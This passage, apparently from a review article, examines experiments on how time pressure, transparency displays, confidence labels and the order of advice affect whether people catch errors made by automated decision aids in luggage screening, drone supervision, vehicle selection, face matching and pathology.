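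Rieger and colleagues offer reasons why their result differs from Rice and Keller's. Rice and Keller put participants under much more severe time pressure, which may have forced them to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and people working alone were more accurate than its aid, so it made sense not to rely on it too much.

That last reason fits the unhurried group better than the hurried one. Sensitivity was 2.59 for the aid alone, 2.81 for unhurried participants and 1.96 for hurried ones. Hurried participants were worse than the aid at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, so they had a reason to rely on it more. They may not have known that the aid was better. The instructions warned them that it could make either kind of error, but their only feedback in the main experiment was an overall score after each block, which would not have shown them how they compared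 with the aid.

Time pressure also shifted the response criterion, making participants more reluctant to report a weapon. Rieger and colleagues take this to mean that hurried people wanted more evidence before raising an alarm. But the program recorded a "no threat" answer whenever time ran out, which must have happened more often with five seconds than with ten, so this rule could have produced some of the shift.

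Such time-outs were probably common. Participants were right on about 87% of trials, but the analysis of response times included only about 74% of trials because it was limited to correct answers given before the deadline. Time-outs do not account for the whole gap, since the analysis also excluded very fast and very slow answers and one participant who always timed out on harmless bags.

### What participants left covered

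A person who finds a weapon can stop looking, so how much of that bag they uncover depends partly on luck. Harmless bags give a better measure of how thoroughly people check before they let a bag through. On average, participants uncovered 47.2% of the display for harmless bags and 27.2% for bags with weapons. These figures understate how much of each bag participants saw, because the bags did not fill the display.

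Participants uncovered more of the harmless bags than of the dangerous ones, by 22.7 percentage points with a ten-second limit and 16.8 with a five-second limit. The difference was 22.0 points without the aid and 18.0 with it. If participants uncovered the same amount of the dangerous bags in every condition, the shorter limit reduced how much of the harmless bags they uncovered by about six points, and the aid reduced it by about four.

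People partly compensated for the shorter limit by moving the window about 30% faster. However, unhurried participants took about six and a half seconds to clear a harmless bag, so a five-second limit forced many people to stop sooner than they would have chosen.

These two reductions are not enough to show that time pressure increases automation bias. People search less under time pressure even without an aid, and they search less with an aid even when they have plenty of time. The question is whether the aid reduces checking more when people are hurried. The extra drop is

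(hurried, no aid − hurried, aid) − (unhurried, no aid − unhurried, aid),

where each term is the amount of a harmless bag that participants uncovered. Rieger and colleagues found no significant extra drop. Their results fit two separate reductions that add up, from roughly 52% of the display for an unhurried person without the aid to roughly 42% for a hurried person with it. But they were comparing groups of only 24 and 21 people, so they could have missed a moderate extra drop.

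The averages also combine harmless bags framed in green with those framed in red. If participants searched less after a green verdict and more after a red one, the reduction after a green verdict would be larger than four points. A missing check also does the most damage after a green verdict, because nobody else will open the bag.

The two groups started with equal numbers, but Rieger and colleagues excluded three participants from the hurried group because they either never responded or never uncovered any of the image before answering in the second half of the experiment. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how people search, but they would be the most worrying operators to give a veto. Another participant, who stayed in most of the analysis, never searched a harmless bag when the aid was available.

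Participants also searched the images more selectively when they had less time. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in its usual quarter, but with ten seconds its location made no difference. Earlier research on time pressure describes the same filtering, which works well unless a threat is somewhere unusual.

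The mouse method removes peripheral vision, and a person may uncover a knife without noticing it. Moving a mouse also takes more effort than moving one's eyes, which could make people check less than usual. But Rieger and colleagues cite a 2009 eye-tracking experiment by McCarley that found a similar pattern in luggage screening. People told to put speed first inspected less of the image, and looked at fewer places for less time.

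Airport screeners also see far fewer weapons. If one bag in a thousand held a weapon, only about one in 280 of this aid's red verdicts would be right, and screeners might learn to ignore them. Newer systems for detecting explosives in cabin bags highlight the suspicious area, showing the screener where to start checking. In *Benefits of decision support systems in relation to task difficulty*, 100 professional screeners detected more bombs with such a system.

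### Letters in a simulated medical image

Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* used the mouse method again, but with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure varied from image to image in one experiment and between blocks of images in the other. The aid supported participants' decisions but did not act by itself, so there was no automated action to veto.

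Time pressure reduced participants' sensitivity only when they worked without the aid. Participants searched less when they were hurried and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking it. Participants working with the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone, with or without severe time pressure.

A hospital manager might find this reassuring, since the aid apparently cancelled out the effect of the hurry. But the overall result can stay the same while people catch far fewer of the aid's mistakes. Suppose that an aid is right 95% of the time, that a person alone is right 85% of the time when unhurried and 75% when hurried, and that the two err independently. When the two disagree, the unhurried person gives way half of the time and the hurried person three quarters of the time. Their final accuracy is then

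unhurried: 0.85 + 0.50 × (0.95 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.85) = 0.90

hurried: 0.75 + 0.75 × (0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 0.75) = 0.90.

In this invented example, the unhurried person and the hurried person are both right 90% of the time, which is worse than the aid alone. But the unhurried person stops about 43% of the aid's wrong verdicts, while the hurried person stops only about 19%. The example fits the pattern of the medical results and shows why unchanged accuracy is poor evidence that a safeguard still works.

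### Advice before or after the inspection

In the luggage experiment with the mouse, participants knew the aid's verdict before they saw the bag. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) tested whether this order matters. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each luggage X-ray. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. The aid's advice appeared before participants inspected the image in the first experiment and afterwards in the second. Participants made the final decision themselves in both experiments, so neither tested a veto.

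When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure reduced people's performance with or without an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure reduced performance only for people working alone. Time pressure did not improve performance in either experiment, contrary to Rice and Keller's finding, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

One possible explanation is that early advice shapes the search. Someone who has just seen a green circle may look less carefully, and a short time limit makes the search even worse. If the advice comes after the search, the person looks without knowing the verdict, and the aid then adds a second opinion unaffected by the time limit. However, Rieger and Manzey changed the order between experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed. As in the medical task, the lack of a time-pressure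 effect does not show that people caught more of the aid's mistakes.

Research on AI advice gives some support for having people make their own judgment before they see the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports this benefit in an experiment with trainee teachers. Participants in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) also recorded their own answer before they saw the advice.

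*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) tested a variation in which the advice appeared only if it contradicted the person's own answer. Wrong advice contradicted people's answers 74% of the time, and they kept their right answer in 84% of those cases, so they rejected about 62% of wrong advice. Right advice contradicted their answers 11% of the time, and they kept their wrong answer in 41% of those cases, so they rejected about 4% of right advice. People followed the advice less than in the comparison condition, but overall performance was not significantly different.

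A person who judges each case before seeing the aid's answer has to inspect every case, including the many that the aid would have got right. An operator with dozens of proposals to check may not have time for that. In the drone and aircraft simulations with veto boxes, the operator instead saw the computer's proposal first.

### Why the results differ

The severity of a time limit depends on how long the task takes. Five seconds was tight but workable for a person who would otherwise spend six and a half seconds on a harmless bag. If the limit is too short for people to form their own opinion, they can do little but follow the aid. That could explain why Rice and Keller's participants complied more while those in the luggage experiment with the mouse did not.

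Reliability matters because following the aid more often helps only if the aid is better than the hurried person. But reliability cannot explain all the results. Rieger and Manzey used highly reliable aids in both their luggage and medical experiments, yet time pressure reduced aided performance in the luggage task when the advice came first and did not in the medical one. Tunstall and Rice's result suggests that the difficulty of the search may account for some of this difference. None of these experiments varied severity, reliability, difficulty and the order of advice together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

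Testing only two time limits is another weakness. A time-accuracy function describes how performance improves as people get more time, and often takes the form

sensitivity = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))),

where t is the time available, λ is the level a person would reach with unlimited time, β is how quickly they approach it, and δ is the time before they have any useful information. An aid could help people reach their best level sooner, or it could raise that level. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, applied this kind of analysis to luggage screening with two types of aid, one that helped people gather information and one that helped them choose an action.

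A designer choosing a decision window needs something like this curve. Rieger and colleagues' luggage experiment supplies two points, a sensitivity of 1.96 with five seconds and 2.81 with ten. Two points are too few to determine the curve's three unknowns, so they do not show whether seven seconds would have been enough or whether fifteen would have helped much more.

### Five or ten seconds to correct a target image

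One image-screening experiment combined a real veto with two time limits. Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, had 24 students supervise a simulated drone that took pictures at ten points along its route. Software drew red boxes around the vehicles it classified as targets. The student could accept, correct or reject the boxes. If the student did nothing within the time limit, which was five seconds in one condition and ten in the other, the system accepted the boxes unchanged.

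The software identified the right targets either 80% or 40% of the time, and the students did not know which to expect. They also had to deal with intruding aircraft, suggested changes of route and a warning light. Each student worked for about seven minutes under each of the four combinations of reliability and time limit. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Software's reliability | Five-second limit | Ten-second limit |
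|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 85.5% | 77.8% |

Liu and colleagues report that students were significantly more accurate with the shorter limit (p = .016). They suggest that ten seconds was so long that people lost interest in the task.

However, the published averages do not match this analysis. In a design like this one, the sum of squares for each factor, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for, should be 24 times the squared difference between its two averages. That gives about 263 for the time limit and 341 for reliability, but the paper lists these figures the other way round. The most likely explanation is that the analysis swaps the two factors' labels. If so, the significant result is that students were more accurate with the less reliable software, and the effect of the time limit is not significant (p = .069).

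The same labels are swapped in the response time results. Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that students responded faster when the software was less reliable. With the labels corrected, the significant result is that students responded faster with the shorter time limit, as one would expect, averaging 2.4 seconds instead of 2.7 (p = .001).

Even the shorter limit was about twice the average response time, so it probably put little pressure on most students. The accuracy scores may also leave out the errors that matter most with a veto, which are wrong boxes that went through because nobody responded. Liu and colleagues note that when time ran out, the system could move on to the next target without recording an incorrect decision. The paper does not report how often time ran out or how many of the software's wrong selections the students stopped under either limit.

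## Accepting or rejecting advice on uncrewed vehicles in 25 or 12 seconds

Liu and colleagues' time limits put little pressure on their students. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, set a limit much closer to the time people need. Their participants had either 25 or 12 seconds per mission to accept or reject an automated recommendation of which uncrewed vehicle to send. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display, which showed the reasoning behind the recommendation, improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter time. Participants did not have a veto, because the aid could not send a vehicle by itself.

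### Choosing between two vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) describes the task in detail. It reports a later experiment with 131 students and screens adapted from the earlier one. A map shows a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has three scores, for how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it will use. Lower scores are better, and a list of percentages shows how much each one matters for that mission. The map also has four yellow symbols for conditions such as rain, which raise or lower a vehicle's scores only if they are on its route.

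An aid called the Recommender labels the vehicle it recommends Plan A and the other Plan B. An operator who chooses Plan B rejects its advice.

Suppose that arrival time makes up 80% of the decision, and that the first vehicle scores 20 on it and the second scores 25, where lower is better. Rain on the first vehicle's route adds 10 to its score, which makes the second vehicle the better choice. If the aid doesn't account for the rain, it will recommend the first.

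The low-transparency display shows only how much importance the aid gave each score, so a participant has to spot the rain and redo the sum to catch this mistake. The high-transparency display adds bar graphs of the adjusted scores. Above each bar are the conditions the aid took into account and the amount it added or subtracted for each. A participant can catch the mistake by noticing that the first vehicle's bar has no rain symbol. But the display also puts a green border around the vehicle the aid considers better on each score, so a person who looks only at the colours will see support for the wrong answer.

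In the later experiment, the aid recommended the wrong vehicle on 25% of missions. On a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, it made a mistake too small to change the answer. Tatasciore and colleagues included these harmless mistakes so that participants who found a mistake had to work out whether it mattered, which takes more time than rejecting the advice immediately.

### Two ways to lose accuracy

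The lower accuracy at 12 seconds could mean that people rejected more correct advice, accepted more wrong advice, or both. Suppose that 25 of 100 recommendations are wrong and that people make six more errors under the shorter limit. The share of wrong recommendations that they reject would fall by 24 percentage points if all six errors were acceptances of wrong advice, but would stay the same if all six were rejections of correct advice.

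*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises Tatasciore and Loft's result as a fall in the detection of the aid's errors, but does not give the size of the fall.

In the later experiment, participants had up to 25 seconds, and their correct decisions took an average of 11.7 seconds with the low-transparency display and 10.7 seconds with the high-transparency one. When they practised without the aid, they took about 14 seconds and got about 83% right. A 12-second limit would therefore leave enough time for a typical decision with the aid, but not for a typical calculation without it, at least until people got faster with practice.

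Participants' own calculations were right 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the aid. If their errors were independent of the aid's, the participant was about 1.6 times as likely as the aid to be right when the two disagreed. If a shorter time limit cut participants' own accuracy below 75%, the aid would be the more likely to be right, so catching fewer of its errors at 12 seconds would not by itself show automation bias.

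### How close this comes to a veto

Like an operator with a veto, each participant saw one proposal and had a short time to accept or reject it. All the evidence was on the screen, whereas in the simulated weapon release the operator had to remember a message from the chat window.

The main difference from a veto is what happens if the person does nothing. In the later experiment, the program recorded a missing answer as an error and moved on to the next mission. With a veto, the system would have gone ahead with Plan A, so an unanswered recommendation would count as a success if it was right, though still as a failure if it was wrong. If people behaved the same way, a veto would therefore raise overall accuracy without changing the catch rate.

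Operators with a veto might behave differently from the participants in this experiment. Participants had a reason to finish because a missing answer was always an error. When an operator has a veto over an aid that is right three times out of four, doing nothing is usually correct and takes no effort.

People may also use the time differently if they can finish early. Tatasciore and Loft write that participants decided "after" 25 or 12 seconds, which could mean they had to wait until the time was up. In that case, participants with 25 seconds saved no time by accepting the advice quickly, so they might as well have checked it. An operator with other work would save time by accepting the advice quickly and moving on.

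Rejecting advice was also easier than it would often be in practice, because there was only one alternative. In the later experiment, participants learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right, and the aid was wrong about once every four missions. A system that people trusted to act unless stopped would presumably make far fewer mistakes, and operators might not find out about the ones they missed.

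### Better explanations and more agreement

The later experiment has separate results for right and wrong advice. The table combines the results of its participants, and the overall figures are averages weighted by how often the aid was right, which was on 75% of missions.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
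| Correct overall | 82.5% | 86.5% |

(One of the paper's own tables gives the two acceptance rates the other way round, which contradicts its text and its more detailed table.)

Almost all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. The share of correct proposals that people failed to accept fell from 14% to 9%, while the share of wrong proposals they caught barely changed. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.0, so people became better at telling correct advice from wrong, but they also became more inclined to agree. An operator with a veto and this display might interrupt the system less often when it is right, but would let through about as many errors as before.

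In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the high-transparency display similarly made people more likely to agree with the aid, and improved the acceptance of right advice more than the rejection of wrong advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, high transparency made people more accurate and faster, lowered their workload and increased their trust, but did not significantly improve the rejection of wrong advice.

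People may read an explanation mainly to reassure themselves that the advice makes sense. A detailed account of a wrong calculation can look convincing unless the reader compares it with the map. A hurried person is likely to skip that comparison, which could explain why the extra information did not protect Tatasciore and Loft's participants from the effect of the shorter limit. The group has also found that transparency does not remove the harm done by a competing task.

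People's beliefs about how reliable the aid is seem to matter too. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) compared two levels of transparency with more and less reliable aids. More transparency helped people reject the less reliable aid's wrong advice and stopped them from neglecting its good advice, but it did not help them catch the highly reliable aid's mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people using the highly reliable aid may not have examined the information closely enough. This is discouraging for vetoes, because designers are more likely to let a system act by default if it is rarely wrong.

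Removing the recommendation does not solve the problem either. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues compared people given a recommendation with people given only supporting information. Those without a recommendation seemed to examine the information more carefully, but they decided more slowly and less accurately. Extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

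### Showing how confident the aid is

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested the effect of showing people the aid's confidence. About half of the students in the later experiment saw each recommendation labeled with a confidence level. "Highly confident" meant that the aid was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%.

Students who saw confidence labels rejected 74% of wrong advice when the aid was labelled somewhat confident but only 64% when it was labelled highly confident. They also accepted more right advice when it was labelled highly confident. Overall, they did no better than students without labels, because their extra caution on some missions roughly cancelled out their extra trust on others.

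The labels directed most of the students' scrutiny to the recommendations where most of the errors were. In each block of 100 missions, 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations had the lower label. At the reported rates, students failed to reject about five of those 20, and about two of the five wrong recommendations with the higher label. But a person who sees "highly confident" has been told to expect only one error in ten, so each error is harder to catch. Combining the labels with the high-transparency display did not remove this effect.

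Tatasciore and colleagues discuss an earlier, more encouraging experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who saw an icing aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But that aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of its low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. In the vehicle experiment, the aid was right more than half the time even at its lower confidence level, so the same rule would have made people less accurate.

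### Paying for a check

None of these measures shows directly whether people checked the advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) recorded one kind of checking in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants in a similar vehicle task could check the aid with a calculator, but lost money each time they did. The financial rewards also made some decisions riskier than others.

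When more was at stake, people used the calculator more often and rejected more wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload. This suggests that people decide whether a check is worthwhile. With a short decision window, checking takes time instead of money, and an operator may have too little time even when a mistake would be serious.

Greater transparency reduced use of the calculator without making decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because people decided faster on the high-risk missions and were no less accurate. That is reasonable if people were checking the advice on the display instead, but the calculator records don't show whether they read the display carefully or found it reassuring and stopped checking.

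*Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested whether people would make better use of detailed information if they chose when to see it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, the aid was right 80% of the time. The students chose high transparency on only 39% and 43% of missions, although there was no penalty for doing so. In the second experiment, they could open it with one click at any time during the mission, yet 21 of the 88 students never did.

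Students in the first experiment tended to choose it for missions they had rated as difficult. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but an aid can also be wrong about a mission that looks easy. Letting students choose did not improve their accuracy or help them reject wrong advice.

Higher risk made little difference this time. Students chose high transparency on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference, and they were no better at rejecting wrong advice when the risk was high. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of financial incentive as Loft and colleagues, so reminding operators of the consequences may not reliably make them check. These students had 24 or 30 seconds for each decision. Neither experiment varied the time limit, but many students left the extra information unopened even without a tight deadline.

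### Workload and responsibility

Tatasciore and Loft's participants reported a higher workload with 12 seconds than with 25. In Liu and colleagues' drone experiment, where students did have a veto, average workload was 38 out of 100 with the five-second limit and 34 with the ten-second limit. Liu and colleagues treated the difference as not significant (p = .050). The software's reliability made almost no difference to workload, although the less reliable software left far more for the students to correct.

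Those students had a second veto. When the drone met an unexpected threat, the software proposed a new route, and the drone changed course if the student did not respond in time. Some of the changes were unnecessary. Students took about three seconds to respond, but each session had only two such proposals, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many unnecessary changes went through.

A hurried person may also feel less responsible for the decision. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision and with or without AI advice. If they did not answer in time, the program moved on to the next case, so they had no veto. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at an average of 73.3 with the longer limit and 70.8 with the shorter one (p = .01).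 The AI's advice had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1.

Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as evidence that such pressure leads to overreliance on AI. However, the effect is less than two and a half points on a 200-point scale, and they do not report how often participants followed the advice or how often it was wrong. Skitka found more errors among students who felt less responsible, but did not vary the time limit.

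## AI advice on faces, tumours and other judgements when time is short

Researchers can test whether advice changes people's minds by asking for an answer before they show the advice and again afterwards. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, in which the person is the judge and the AI is the advisor. If somebody answers "no", sees the AI's "yes" and switches, the advice very probably caused the switch. In Tatasciore and Loft's vehicle task, however, the advice was on the screen from the start, so a participant who sent the wrong vehicle might have followed the aid or might have made the same mistake without it.

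Researchers can also count helpful and harmful switches separately, which suits one definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines it as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

Participants who answer before seeing the AI's advice may defend their answer, so the results may not apply to operators with a veto, who usually see the machine's proposal first.

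### Faces seen for two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues used the method to study facial recognition. They asked 129 US residents to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants saw 26 pairs for two seconds each, 26 for five seconds and 26 for ten. After each pair vanished, they had unlimited time to answer and say how confident they were. They then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The system only advised them, so they had no veto.

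| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Trials with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

(The figures for first answers follow from the published final accuracy and the published average of the two.)

Participants switched to the system's answer significantly more often after two seconds than after ten (p = .005), so the paper's title says that time pressure increases reliance on automation. But people can switch only when the system contradicts their first answer and, as Hua and colleagues point out, a highly accurate system does this more often when those first answers are worse.

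There were only two possible answers and the system was nearly always right, so the share of first answers that differed from the system's was close to the share that were wrong. Roughly 36% differed after two seconds and 32% after ten. Participants therefore switched in about 49% of disagreements after the short view and 47% after the long one. If they had switched in 47% of disagreements in both cases, the overall switching rate would still have risen from 14.8% after the long view to about 17% after the short one, so most of the increase could have happened without any change in their attitude to the machine.

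The system made two errors per person at each viewing time. On those pairs, its advice cut the share of correct answers by 44% of its starting level after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The differences between viewing times were not significant (p = .290), so the experiment did not show that time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. With so few errors, it could easily have missed such an effect. An earlier version with easier faces found a similar pattern, which was also not significant.

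According to the published counts, participants had already made more than half of the system's mistakes themselves before they saw its decision. Across all viewing times, their first answers were right on only about 45% of the pairs the system got wrong. They then switched from right to wrong on 18% of these pairs, which left a catch rate of about 27%. Hua and colleagues had created the errors from pairs that were hardest for a real facial recognition network to classify, and these pairs were evidently hard for people too.

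An operator who makes the same mistakes as the machine will let its errors through without deferring to it, and counting how often operators switch their answers misses these cases. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of pathologists, examines the further danger that wrong AI output may reinforce a wrong opinion. In the face task, participants were much more likely to become more confident after the system had agreed with them.

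Participants' willingness to switch depended on how sure they were, and hardly at all on whether the system was right. The photographs were gone by then, so they had nothing left to check. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched on 30% of trials when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been certain switched on 6.7% in both cases.

### Ten seconds to estimate tumour cells

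Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If the sample contains too little tumour DNA, a genetic test may miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists usually judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later saw the same images with estimates from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI never entered an estimate itself, so the experts had nothing to veto.

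An estimate can move part of the way towards advice, so researchers need a finer measure than a count of switches. The usual one is the weight of advice,

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, but people move only about 30% of the way on average.

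Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always falls between 0 and 1. They divided the distance between the first and final estimates by that distance plus the distance from the final estimate to the advice. The pathologist in the example again scores 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. On this measure, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = .017).

The variant ignores the direction of the change. If the pathologist had gone from 20% to 10%, the ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5, showing a move away from the AI's advice. The variant gives 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, as if the pathologist had moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's advice.

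The experts gave their estimates two weeks apart. Experts who judge the same image twice rarely give exactly the same figure, so even someone who ignored the AI would score above zero for reliance. When the experts worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points under time pressure and 13.6 without it. If the hurried estimates were also less consistent, reliance would appear to rise under the countdown even if the experts gave the AI no more weight. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how large this effect was.

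Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis takes direction into account, but an erratic first estimate is a poorer predictor of the final one, so the same doubt remains.

As a stricter test, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side moved to the wrong side with incorrect AI advice. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, correct AI advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The advice therefore caused slightly more errors at this threshold than it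 corrected, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including the many for which the AI was on the correct side of the line and could not have misled anyone. The rate of wrongful acceptance is higher among cases in which the AI could have overturned a correct judgement. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side for four of the 20 images and experts working alone got three quarters of those right. There would then be 84 such cases, and the 38 wrongful acceptances would be 45% of them.

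According to the paper's abstract, time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe. In the 19 overturned judgements under the countdown, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the other 19. But the errors varied widely within each set, and a simple test that treats the cases as independent gives a p-value of about .19, so the difference could well be due to chance.

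More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The model predicts a reliance score about 0.18 lower for experts with more than 15 years' experience than for those with less than five. Experts relied more on the AI when they felt more confident in their assisted estimates, although that confidence may have come from seeing that the AI's figure was close to their own.

### More time to reject a wrong prediction

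The photographs in the face task disappeared before the advice appeared, while the pathologists saw the image and the advice together for ten seconds. Several experiments suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on which part of the process it shortens.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a course from ten facts about each student, such as past failures and hours of study. They practised on 15 cases with feedback and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more cases with the AI's prediction shown alongside the facts. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, with nine cases at each duration, and could not move on early, so deciding quickly saved them no time. They gave the final answer themselves rather than holding a veto over the AI's.

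In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. They chose cases in which participants should have known enough to notice. Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. The rejection rate rose by an estimated one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval equivalent to a rise of 1.5 to 27 points over the whole range.

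On the other 28 cases, participants rejected only about 10% of the predictions at every time limit, although the AI was wrong on about seven of them. Extra time helped people catch the errors they knew how to recognise but had no visible effect on the others. The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it cannot show how much the hurried participants deferred to the AI and how much they judged the cases less well.

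A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether a system could ration time by allowing 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Participants also knew three useful facts about each student that the AI did not. The most revealing cases are those in which the AI had low confidence and was wrong:

| Group | Catch rate on low-confidence errors |
|---|---|
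| 17.5 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| 25 seconds for low-confidence cases | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% |

On cases the AI got wrong, people who had 25 seconds per case and saw its prediction were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who had the same time but no AI. The extra time therefore undid only a small part of the harm from seeing a wrong prediction.

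The group that also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high did significantly better than the other assisted groups. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this label from the effect of the extra time, because nobody had the label without the extra time. Across all 40 cases, every group that used the AI scored between 61% and 62%, about the same as people without it.

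Rationing time without an explanation also had an unexpected drawback. Participants in that group agreed with the AI's high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random time limits. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these participants came to distrust the AI because they had the most time to study its predictions when it was least reliable.

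### More time to accept advice

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that participants were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to reconsider their answer. This appears to contradict the idea that time pressure increases reliance on AI. Participants gave a first answer, saw the suggestion and then gave a final answer, and they had no veto. The researchers separately varied the time for studying the problem before the first answer and the time for reconsidering after the suggestion. The effect of study time differed between the two tasks, spatial reasoning and estimating a number of objects.

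Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared two ways of presenting AI advice in one experiment. Participants treated imaginary sick aliens using rules that linked symptoms to medicines. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the problem, and another saw it only after giving a first answer. Others worked without the AI or saw a mixture of all three arrangements. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants always chose the medicine themselves, so the experiment did not test a veto.

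Some participants saw a timer for the session and another that suggested 60 seconds per alien. Those who had already given an answer then had a suggested 20 seconds to revise it. Participants could take longer than suggested, but the timers clearly hurried them. People working alone took 86 seconds per alien without timers and 44 with them.

In the main experiment, each of the 316 participants worked either with timers throughout or with none. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior.

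| When the AI's recommendation appeared | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| With the problem | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% |

The increase was significant when the recommendation came with the problem (p = .008), and Swaroop and colleagues describe the smaller increase in the other group as marginal. The two increases differ by 10 percentage points, but the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 8.5 points for that difference, so the result does not establish that asking for an answer first protects hurried people. Some of the agreement was also coincidence, because people working alone would sometimes have chosen the same inferior medicine.

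The change barely affected overall scores. When the recommendation was on the screen from the start, time pressure lowered accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.74. The drop was small because an 18-point rise on the 40% of problems where the AI fell short affects about seven problems in every hundred, and an inferior medicine still earned half a mark.

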